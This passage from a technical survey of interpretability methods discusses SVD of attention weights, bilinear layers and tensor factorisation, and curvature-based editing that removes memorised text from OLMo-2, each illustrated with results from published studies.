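Merullo and colleagues asked whether the weights alone reveal these connections. They computed a *composition score* by multiplying the matrix an earlier head writes through by the matrix a later head reads through, then dividing the size of the result by the sizes of the two matrices. For whole heads the scores were noisy, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. The connections became clearer when they split the earlier head's value-output matrix by SVD and scored each of its 64 pieces separately. In one inhibition head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the average.

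The singular value cancels out of this score. For a rank-one piece σuvᵀ, the product and the size of the piece are both proportional to σ, so the score depends only on how strongly the later head's matrix reads the direction u. A piece with a small singular value can therefore score higher than one with a large singular value.

To test the selected pieces, Merullo and colleagues used an inhibition score, defined as the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Removing the highest-scoring piece from one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. They also replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of the direction its selected piece writes, using 200 sentences in which the correct name came first half the time. Multiples of one sign suppressed the first name and multiples of the other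 sign suppressed the second, whichever name was correct. Since the replacement contained no information about the names, the direction must encode a name's position.

Pushing on a direction can change behaviour even if the network does not normally use that direction. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues transplanted the signal in these directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. A vector optimised directly for this purpose in earlier work reached 111.5% and 45.1% on the same two measures. The directions carry much of the signal, but the rest of the network still influences the answer.

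A second task replaced names with household objects. The prompt listed N objects, then N − 1 of them in a new order, and the model had to supply the missing one. With more than two objects, one direction was not enough, so Merullo and colleagues varied three inhibition pieces together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the mover head to different list positions. The regions became narrower as the list grew and began to break up at about nine or ten objects. Setting the pieces to values in the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, this raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

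The experimenters supplied the correct position, so these gains show what later layers can do with the signal, not that the model can produce it. The experiments still suggest a channel that serves at least two vocabularies, people's names and household objects. The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary lists, for example after "serotonin, dopamine, and". The evidence does not fully meet the three tests of a shared component. Steering the pieces works with both names and objects, but the removal experiments used only names, and the inhibition score does not measure whether the model keeps its knowledge of the symbols.

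The same approach failed for induction, a better-known general rule. In a sequence such as A B A, an *induction head* attends to the token that followed A last time, so that the model can predict B. It relies on an earlier head that records, at each token, which token came before. Merullo and colleagues found no singular piece that stood out in the connection between these two heads. A plausible reason is that the connection must carry the token's identity, which takes many directions, whereas a position in a short list takes only one or a few. An ideal copying operation would be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its singular values would all be equal, so SVD would give no basis for choosing one set of pieces over another.

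### Singular directions within a circuit

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used a task, rather than a second head, to select singular directions. They decomposed the query-key and value-output matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with both matrices in each MLP layer. They gave each singular piece a mask value m between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values. In the value-output and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with the piece's response to a *corrupted* prompt, a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer.

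On the task with John and Mary, the masks removed about 91% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", they removed about 97%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. On a third task, where the model must give a year later than one in the prompt, the masked model had an exact-match score of 0.33, although its output probabilities stayed about as close to the original model's as on the first task. A small set of directions thus reproduces much of the model's behaviour on some tasks, but the pruned model is not always a good substitute for the full one.

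Ahmad and colleagues then examined one head that helps to copy names. One of its query-key directions scored names positively, averaging 3.5, and action words such as "went" and "gave" negatively, averaging −4.4. Another responded most strongly to the first mention of a name. Both apply to many different names, so they are general within that vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues observed what the directions respond to, but they acknowledge that their method does not fully establish what each direction causes.

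For pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues did intervene. To see which words a direction promotes, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for words. Some directions promoted "he" and "his", and others "she" and "her". They then replaced the activity along these directions with its average for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. Doubling the strength raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times normal strength both reached 100%. The directions clearly influence the pronoun, but the perfect reversal the researchers emphasise occurs only when the intervention is amplified.

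The words a direction promotes are also a poor guide to when it is in use. One direction that promotes "he" and "his" had an average activity of 0.115 in prompts calling for "he" and −0.453 in prompts calling for "she", so it was more active, with the opposite sign, in the feminine prompts.

Masks cannot correct a poor choice of directions, because they only rescale the pieces that SVD supplies. If SVD returns the mixed pieces for the two separate copies of R, masks trained on days and on notes must both keep all four pieces, so they overstate sharing just as masks over single weights can. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposed using the singular pieces of MLP matrices directly, without training an auxiliary model, partly because they remain faithful to the original weights. This is an advantage over approximations of a layer, but it does not show that the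 pieces are the right ones, since the mixed and the separate pieces both add up exactly to I⊗R.

The pieces must also be perpendicular, and their number cannot exceed the rank of the matrix. If the codes for Tuesday and re overlap, as superposition makes likely, no set of perpendicular reading directions can match both codes exactly. Ablation-based methods don't require the pieces to be perpendicular or limit their number to the rank.

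### Large singular values and small effects

The main objection to ranking pieces by singular value is that a piece with a large singular value may have little effect on the network's behaviour. Its effect also depends on how large the activations are along its input direction, and later layers may not use its output direction.

Merullo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a single piece to keep in each inhibition head. The original model's average inhibition score was about 0.7. Keeping only the piece with the highest composition score reduced it to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04.

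Similarly, in the pronoun task, one direction had a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any other direction Ahmad and colleagues list for this task, and it promoted words such as "herself" and "her". Its mask was nearly zero, and its average activity barely differed between masculine prompts (0.755) and feminine ones (0.774). By contrast, a direction with a singular value of 4.6 kept a mask of 1. Because the corrupted prompt fills in whatever the mask removes, a contribution that is the same in both prompts survives even when the mask is zero. The near-zero mask therefore shows that the stronger direction does not help to choose between pronouns, but not whether the model needs its constant contribution.

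The largest directions may often capture what many inputs have in common. Brown studied SVD in image-recognition networks and reported that the top direction was consistently harder to interpret than the others. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, which appear in many classes of image. A direction like this may be always on rather than part of any particular rule.

Small singular values can matter too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared weight matrices from the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the predictions of random matrix theory for untrained weights. Departures from these predictions suggest that training has shaped the corresponding directions. A later version of the paper reports clear departures among both the smallest and the largest singular values. At both ends, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of variation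 in the activations. A small singular value might mean, for example, that the network has learned to pass on very little of a direction in which the activations vary a lot. Deleting the smallest components as noise could then remove something the network learned.

An obvious reply is to weight directions by the data. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs. If W′ is an approximation to W, the average squared error in the layer's output is

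E‖(W − W′)x‖² = ‖(W − W′)C^(1/2)‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Applying SVD to WC^(1/2) instead of W therefore finds the pieces that contribute most to the output on actual inputs. A direction that the activations never use gets no weight, however large its singular value was.

This correction creates a new problem for shared rules. Suppose 90% of the inputs to the two separate copies of R are days and 10% are notes, with both items of each list equally common. The weighted singular values are then about 1.34, 0.67, 0.45 and 0.22. The ties are gone and the pieces now separate the lists, which happens to be correct. But if days and notes are equally common, the ties return and the pieces can mix again. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so the apparent degree of sharing changes only because the data does.

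Weighting by the activations also leaves out what happens after the layer. For example, in a search for new connections in *Talking Heads*, the piece with the highest composition score for the mover head, among all earlier heads, came from a head outside the known circuit. Removing this piece changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Its head seemed to attend to words that would fit the current sentence, such as a food after "eating", so Merullo and colleagues tested the piece on ordinary text instead. Adding a large multiple of its output direction raised the mover head's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, with inconsistent results across examples. Bushnaq and colleagues compare parameter decomposition to an SVD that accounts for this later processing, because it groups parts of a matrix by their effects on the rest of the network.

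## Bilinear layers and tensor factorisation

The nonlinear function between an MLP layer's two matrices prevents SVD from treating them as one. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed studying bilinear MLP layers, which avoid this obstacle. Their weights combine into a single *third-order tensor*, a three-dimensional array of numbers. Tensors are useful for telling shared rules from copies because a tensor may have only one decomposition into rank-one pieces, while a matrix of rank two or more always has many.

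### From two matrices to one tensor

A *bilinear layer* multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

If wₕ and vₕ are the h-th rows of W and V, hidden unit h computes (wₕ·x)(vₕ·x). Written out in full, this is

g(x)ₕ = Σⱼ Σₖ Wₕⱼ Vₕₖ xⱼ xₖ.

Sharkey sets Bₕⱼₖ = Wₕⱼ Vₕₖ, so the tensor B fully specifies what the layer computes. Each entry gives the effect of one pair of inputs on one hidden unit. In a transformer, a matrix P maps the hidden units back into the residual stream. Multiplying B by P gives a tensor that links pairs of inputs directly to outputs.

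The advantage over a ReLU layer is that researchers can trace these links from the weights alone. A ReLU layer multiplies Wx by a list of ones and zeros that marks which units are on. In general, researchers can get that list only by running the layer, which Sharkey points out is circular if the aim is to explain what the layer does. A bilinear layer instead multiplies Wx by Vx, which is a linear function of the input.

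### One output direction at a time

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyse B by choosing a direction in the layer's output, such as the one that makes a particular word more likely. The output along this direction is xᵀQx, where

Q = Σₕ pₕ wₕ vₕᵀ

and pₕ is how strongly hidden unit h writes in the chosen direction. They call Q an *interaction matrix*. Since xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ, only the sum of Qⱼₖ and Qₖⱼ matters, so they replace both entries with their average. This makes Q symmetric without changing the output.

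A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular *eigenvectors*, which are directions that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips but does not turn. The corresponding factors are the *eigenvalues* λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If the eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … have length one, then

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + … .

Each term measures how far the input points along one eigenvector and squares the result. It raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

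The simplest interesting case is a layer that multiplies two inputs, a and b. Its interaction matrix is [[0, ½], [½, 0]], with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the decomposition is

ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²].

If only a is present, both squares equal a² and cancel. If a and b are both 1, the first square is 4 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. A pair of eigenvalues with equal size and opposite signs therefore suggests that the layer responds to two signals only when they occur together.

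### One negator or many

Negation is a rule of this kind. Suppose that a network must reverse the sentiment of m different words when they follow "not". Let sᵢ be the strength of the signal for word i and n the strength of the negation signal, with every signal in its own perpendicular direction. If one negation signal serves all the words, the output for reversed sentiment is

n(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

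The interaction matrix has ½ in each entry that pairs n with a word and zeros everywhere else. For any number of words m, it has only two nonzero eigenvalues, √m/2 and −√m/2. Their eigenvectors combine n with the sum of all the words.

If each word has its own negator, the output is n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₘsₘ, and the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, each repeated m times. The table adds two arrangements. In one, every word responds to both a general negator and its own. In the other, earlier layers have converted all the words into a single sentiment signal s, so this layer only computes ns.

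| Arrangement | Nonzero eigenvalues | With four words |
|---|---|---|
| One negator, separate words | ±√m/2 | ±1 |
| A separate negator for each word | ±½, m times | ±½, four times |
| A general negator and private ones | ±√(m + 1)/2 once, ±½ m − 1 times | ±1.12 once, ±½ three times |
| One negator, one sentiment signal | ±½ | ±½ |

Repeated eigenvalues cause the same trouble as ties between singular values. With two words and two negators, the eigenvectors for ½ may be n₁ + s₁ and n₂ + s₂, or they may be the sum and difference of these, each of which involves both words. An eigenvector that involves every word is therefore not evidence of a shared rule. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is a better guide because it does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors. It is 2 for one shared negator and 2m for m separate ones.

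Even a single pair of eigenvalues does not establish that the words share weights. The same interaction matrix can come from one hidden unit that reads n through W and the sum of the words through V, or from m hidden units that each read n and one word. Deleting a hidden unit breaks negation for every word in the first layer but for only one word in the second. The eigenvectors show that the words respond to the same negation signal, but not how many times the layer stores the multiplication. The pair also resembles the merged piece that read both Sunday and ti, since the part that reads s₁ is inactive when only s₂ is present. Only the last arrangement in the table avoids this problem, because there the words reach the layer through one direction.

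When there are both general and private negators, the largest pair combines them. For four words, its eigenvectors weight the general negator four times as heavily as each private one. Removing the pair would remove all of the general negator's effect on the words and a quarter of each private negator's effect on its own word, so it wouldn't cleanly separate the two kinds.

The choice of output also matters. Suppose each word has its own output, so that "not happy" promotes "sad" and "not clean" promotes "dirty". The interaction matrix for any one output then contains a single product, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, whether the negator is shared or private. To tell the two cases apart, we must compare eigenvectors across outputs. The eigenvectors n + s₁ and n + s₂ overlap if the negator is shared, while n₁ + s₁ and n₂ + s₂ are perpendicular if the negators are private.

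### Negation in a small language model

Pearce and colleagues found a negation circuit in a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters, which they had trained on simple stories. They obtained meaningful output directions using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. One of these directions is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Another is active on the same kinds of words but makes negative words more likely. The two directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

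In the interaction matrix for the direction that promotes positive words, the strongest positive entries paired features for negation with features that promote negative words. Neither kind of feature had much effect by itself. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out from the rest, and they are close to the equal and opposite pair that a single product would give. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone correlated with the actual activity of the output direction at 0.66, and at 0.76 on inputs where that direction was active.

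Several negation features and several sentiment features take part in this one pair, which suggests a shared negator rather than a separate one for each word. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variance, so the remaining eigenvectors could still include negators specific to individual words. The output direction also favours a shared description because it already pools many positive words. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, and their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would remove the pair and check whether negation fails for every word.

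They also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict activity across output features, using this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, predictions from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with its activity. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. This suggests that many outputs depend on only a few input directions, but it does not show whether different outputs use the same ones.

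These figures also depend on the dictionary. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder for the largest model 16 times as long, its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The language model's weights did not change, so a rule may seem to need many eigenvectors only because the output direction was poorly chosen.

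### Splitting the whole tensor into products

Pearce and colleagues also tried a decomposition that needs no output direction. They flattened the tensor's two input dimensions into one and applied SVD to the resulting matrix. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal line, mainly 5. The method found features that several digits share, but these were no easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for individual digits. With flattening, the pieces must also be perpendicular again, and ties are again possible.

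*CP factorisation*, also known as Candecomp or Parafac, keeps the tensor's three dimensions separate. It writes the tensor as

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂ + … + aᵣ⊗bᵣ⊗cᵣ,

with as few terms as possible. Here a⊗b⊗c is the array whose entry in position (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ. For a bilinear layer, each term reads the directions b and c, multiplies the results and writes along a. In the discussion under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026), the post's author notes that a bilinear layer already has this form, with one term for each hidden unit. What matters for interpretation is whether some other set of terms would do equally well.

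A theorem by Kruskal gives a condition under which no other set exists. Define k(a) as the largest number k such that any k of the vectors a₁, …, aᵣ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Define k(b) and k(c) in the same way. If

2r + 2 ≤ k(a) + k(b) + k(c),

the terms are unique apart from their order and the scaling of the vectors within each term. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) uses a simpler special case, in which the a's are linearly independent, and so are the b's and the c's. The vectors do not have to be perpendicular, so CP can handle overlapping codes that SVD cannot. In a space of d dimensions, the condition even allows up to 3d/2 − 1 terms.

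To see what this means for negation, give each word its own output direction oᵢ, and suppose that W reads only negators and V only words. With private negators the tensor is

o₁⊗n₁⊗s₁ + … + oₘ⊗nₘ⊗sₘ.

All three sets of vectors are linearly independent, so CP returns exactly these terms and cannot mix the words. This improves on the eigenvectors and SVD, which could both make separate copies look shared.

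With one negator, n appears in every term and k(b) is 1. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that a decomposition can be unique only if all three of these numbers are at least 2, so CP is ambiguous here. The tensor is n combined with the matrix o₁s₁ᵀ + … + oₘsₘᵀ, and any way of splitting that matrix into m rank-one pieces gives a valid decomposition. Because n appears in every term of each of these decompositions, CP can show that the words share a negator, but it does not determine how to divide the rule between words.

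Real layers are less tidy. Swapping wₕ and vₕ in a single hidden unit changes the stored tensor but not what the layer computes, so a common negator may appear on the W side in some units and on the V side in others. Making the tensor symmetric removes this accident, but each product then takes two terms with the same output direction, and they are not unique. For example,

ab = ¼[(2a + b/2)² − (2a − b/2)²]

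is as correct as the earlier formula. With private negators and separate outputs, this freedom stays within each product, so the words still do not mix.

The model with the negation circuit also has too many hidden units for Kruskal's condition to guarantee that the layer's own terms are the only possible ones. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, for which the condition covers at most 767 terms, but each MLP has 2,048 hidden units. The terms might still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) explains.

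### A core for the rule and factors for the symbols

*Tucker factorisation* looks better suited to a rule with several vocabularies. It writes a tensor as a smaller *core* tensor G and three factor matrices:

T(i, j, k) = Σ G(p, q, r) A(i, p) B(j, q) C(k, r),

where the sum runs over p, q and r. The matrices B and C translate the inputs into internal codes, G combines the codes, and A translates the result into an output. The core could hold the rule and the factor matrices the vocabularies.

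The rule "move some number of places along the list" takes Monday and 2 to Wednesday, and the note do and 2 to mi. For lists of seven, the core is a 7 × 7 × 7 array with 49 ones, one for each combination of a starting position and a number of places. The days and the notes can share this core, each with their own matrices for translating items to and from positions.

The core is not unique, however, because the space between it and each factor matrix has no preferred basis, just like the space between an attention head's value and output matrices. Two networks could therefore follow the same rule and have cores that look nothing alike. Requiring the columns of each factor matrix to be perpendicular unit vectors rules out stretching the basis but still allows rotating it.

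How serious this is depends on the rule. If the core were a matrix, as for "next item", we would learn almost nothing from it, because changes of basis can turn any invertible 7 × 7 matrix into any other. A third-order core has 343 entries, but changes of basis on its three sides supply only 147 adjustable numbers, so most pairs of 7 × 7 × 7 cores cannot be converted into each other. If the cores for days and notes could be converted into each other, that would be good evidence that both follow the same rule. For negation with one negator and one sentiment signal, the core is a single number, so any two products would match.

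Matching cores would also not show that days and notes share weights, since two separate copies of the same rule would match too. The size of a joint core is better evidence, because the items need only seven codes if the layer translates both lists into the same positions, but fourteen if it keeps separate copies of the rule.

### Stacks of bilinear layers

The same freedom to change basis exists between the layers of a network. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to simplify stacks of bilinear layers. Its algorithm starts at the input and moves any stretching or skewing in each layer's weights into the next layer, so that the weights left behind preserve lengths and angles. It then ranks the directions between layers by how much they contribute to the final output and discards the least important.

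Dooms and colleagues tested this on a network with three bilinear layers that classifies photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. They could discard about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy. At the four places they examined, their algorithm left between 2 and 13 effective dimensions, compared with between 83 and 229 for SVD. Taking the rest of the network into account thus gives a far simpler description, although some of this simplicity comes from the network itself, because the first two layers mostly combine an input with a constant and so do little real multiplication.

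Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use tensors to compare networks instead of splitting them. They measure the cosine similarity between two networks' tensors after removing differences that do not affect the output, such as a swap of wₕ and vₕ. The result reflects how well the networks' outputs would agree on inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but computing it requires no sampling.

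In one test, an image classifier was trained to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9, which it did 96% of the time. Each method was then scored on how sharply it separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, while comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond.

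Another test used modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, which is the same rule as moving along a circular list. The network's tensor kept changing after the network had reached perfect accuracy on new examples, so training can keep reorganising the weights that implement a rule after the answers stop changing.

To look for a shared rule, it would be useful to compare the part of a network that handles days with the part that handles notes. Tensor similarity can't do this directly, because two perfect copies in separate directions, such as D and N in case B, score zero when their outputs are always perpendicular. Someone would first have to translate one vocabulary's codes into the other's.

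Comparing whole subspaces may be safer than comparing individual directions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on language-model activations under different assumptions learned different dictionaries but recovered stable subspaces. The ambiguity in the negation example has the same form, since eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can rotate within the fixed space they span.

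### The cost of a bilinear model

Most deployed language models are not bilinear. Many use *SwiGLU* layers, which differ from bilinear layers only in that they apply a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two products, Wx or Vx, before multiplying them together. The attention layers in these models also contain a nonlinear function, the softmax. Researchers who want an exact tensor must therefore train a different model or convert an existing one.

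At small scale, training a language model with bilinear layers from the start seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a six-layer model, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same amount of data. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but with equal training time the difference almost vanished. Riggs trained models with about 500 million parameters and found that replacing SwiGLU with bilinear MLPs made practically no difference. Replacing softmax attention as well increased the data needed by about 4%. The replacements did much worse in smaller models, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax attention. Overall, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

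Bilinear layers reduced accuracy more clearly in image classifiers. Dooms and colleagues' bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reported 84.6% accuracy on pictures of clothing for a bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. The paper's own activation function reached 86.2%. On image tasks, the most important eigenvectors of networks using this function had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, but with this function the eigenvectors describe the layer only approximately.

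Existing models can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinear function from its SwiGLU layers over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given ordinary training on the same data, and the gap was still shrinking. The attention layers kept their softmax, however, so the converted model was not a single tensor. A more basic drawback for studying shared rules is that the extra training changes the weights, so a rule that is shared in the converted model may have been stored separately in the original.

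In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximate the original network instead of retraining it. They derive formulas for the quadratic function that best matches an MLP layer, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer, a quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, though they had to refine the formula's result by gradient descent to get this fit. Deep language models are much harder to approximate because errors can build up from layer to layer.

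An ordinary transformer can also be written as an exact tensor, but only for one input at a time. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which expresses the entire network as a fourth-order tensor whose entries depend on the input. Two sentences that use the same rule would generally have different tensors, so a researcher would still have to work out what the tensors have in common.

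## Sorting weight directions by how many inputs depend on them

Loss curvature measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on each direction in the weights. It therefore accounts for what later layers do with a matrix's output, which weighting the matrix by its activations does not. Averaging the curvature over many inputs ranks directions from widely used to rarely used. If many inputs use the same rule but only one uses a given memorised item, the rules should rank near the top.

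### Curvature for one input and for many

The *loss* measures how bad a network's predictions are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, the weights lie near a minimum of the loss, so moving them a small distance ε along a direction d raises the loss by about ½ε²h, where h is the *curvature* along d. A small step therefore raises the loss a lot if h is large, but hardly changes it if h is close to zero.

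The loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved, since a small change to the weights that store an exact passage can stop the model from reproducing it. The curvature can be much smaller when averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction matters for only one input in a million and has curvature 1,000 on that input, while another has curvature 1 on a tenth of all inputs. Their average curvatures are 0.001 and 0.1, so the first direction is a hundred times flatter on average, even though it is a thousand times more curved on the input that depends on it.

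Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use this reversal to separate memorised content from shared mechanisms in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They write that the sharp directions of different examples largely cancel in the average, but "are diluted" would be more accurate, because the curvature they measure is an average of squares and has no negative terms.

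### The K-FAC approximation

A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, so a full table of its curvature, with an entry for every pair of weights, would have a trillion entries. To speed up training, *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which approximates this table using only two tables of a million entries each. For a weight matrix W, the procedure is as follows.

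1. Run many inputs through the network and record the activations a that enter W.
2. For each input, draw an answer at random from the network's own predictions and compute the loss on that answer. Record the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the layer's output, Wa. This step requires no labelled data.
3. Average aaᵀ over the inputs to get the activation covariance A, and average ggᵀ to get the gradient covariance G. (Strictly, these are not covariances, because nobody subtracts the mean first.)
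4. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
5. Combine them into rank-one directions uᵢvⱼᵀ, each with curvature λᵢμⱼ.

The product in the last step comes from the way the loss responds to W. If we move W along uvᵀ, the loss changes at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The average square of this rate is a standard measure of curvature, called the Fisher information:

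h = E[(u·g)²(v·a)²].

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages,

h ≈ E[(u·g)²] E[(v·a)²],

which equals λᵢμⱼ for the eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ. A direction therefore ranks high if the activations often point along the part it reads and the loss is often sensitive to the part it writes. Martens and Grosse call this replacement "a major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions, although it captured the coarse structure of the curvature in a small digit classifier.

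The K-FAC approximation is particularly inaccurate for a rule with two vocabularies. Suppose that days and notes have separate copies of a rule, as in case B, and that each list has one activation direction and one gradient direction, both of strength 1 when the list is in use and 0 otherwise. If 90% of inputs are days and the rest are notes, the exact curvatures of the two copies are 0.9 and 0.1. K-FAC gives 0.81 and 0.01, because it multiplies each list's frequency in the activations by its frequency in the gradients. It also assigns a curvature of 0.09 to a direction that reads days and writes notes, and to one that reads notes and writes days, although no input depends on either.

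If days and notes are equally common, all four directions get 0.25. These ties can make separate copies look shared, as they can in SVD.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tested the ranking on OLMo-2, a family of language models with published training data. They computed A and G from about 20 million tokens. They then rewrote each chosen weight matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

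kept the directions with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero. In the model with 7 billion parameters, they edited the two matrices that feed the hidden units of the MLP in each of three late layers.

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. A second test used the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. They compared their edit with two other methods. The SVD method removes the smallest singular values in another layer, and BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual weights from a list of passages to forget. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

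| Version of the 7B model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit suppressed quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had trained only on passages from the model's training data. This suggests that many memorised texts depend on the same part of the curvature ranking. But SVD did about as well in this model without using any gradients. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of quotations survived the curvature edit and 40% survived the SVD edit. The researchers also used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, so the method depended partly on examples of memorised text.

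An experiment with images gives cleaner evidence because the experimenters knew which labels followed no rule. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the curvature edit removed flat directions, the model could still classify images by general rules. It gave the random label to 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed the random labels equally well but restored fewer correct ones (58.9%).

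Deleting a low-curvature direction can still do damage if the weights have a large coefficient along it. Other researchers use these flat directions as room for new learning. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to them to preserve a language model's existing abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) calculates that the damage is at most ½κ times the squared size of the change, where κ is the highest curvature allowed. Merullo and colleagues instead delete what is already stored there. By the same quadratic estimate, deleting one direction raises the loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the coefficient and λᵢμⱼ is the curvature. They rank directions by λᵢμⱼ alone.

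### Reasoning, facts and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues also ran the edited 7B model on standard tests. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Judging formal arguments | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Science questions, relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Trivia, source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
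| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Facts about named entities, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| School word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

Logical reasoning stayed mostly intact, recall from memory declined, and arithmetic declined more. The apparent gains in reasoning are weaker evidence, because the improvement on the Boolean test amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250, a total implied by scores that change in steps of 0.4 points. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4% on a reasoning task that involves judging whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, perhaps because it requires adding up steps.

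One test covers the rule that would be most useful to examine here, closing a sequence of open brackets. But the model scored 0% both before and after the edit, so the result doesn't show whether different kinds of brackets share weights.

Arithmetic is the most puzzling case, since addition follows a rule at least as strictly as logic does. In a word problem about three flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, including the correct multiplications, but gave the final sum as 220 instead of 260. The edit had damaged the calculation but not the plan for solving the problem. Accuracy also fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on university-level mathematics questions, while it barely changed on computer science questions.

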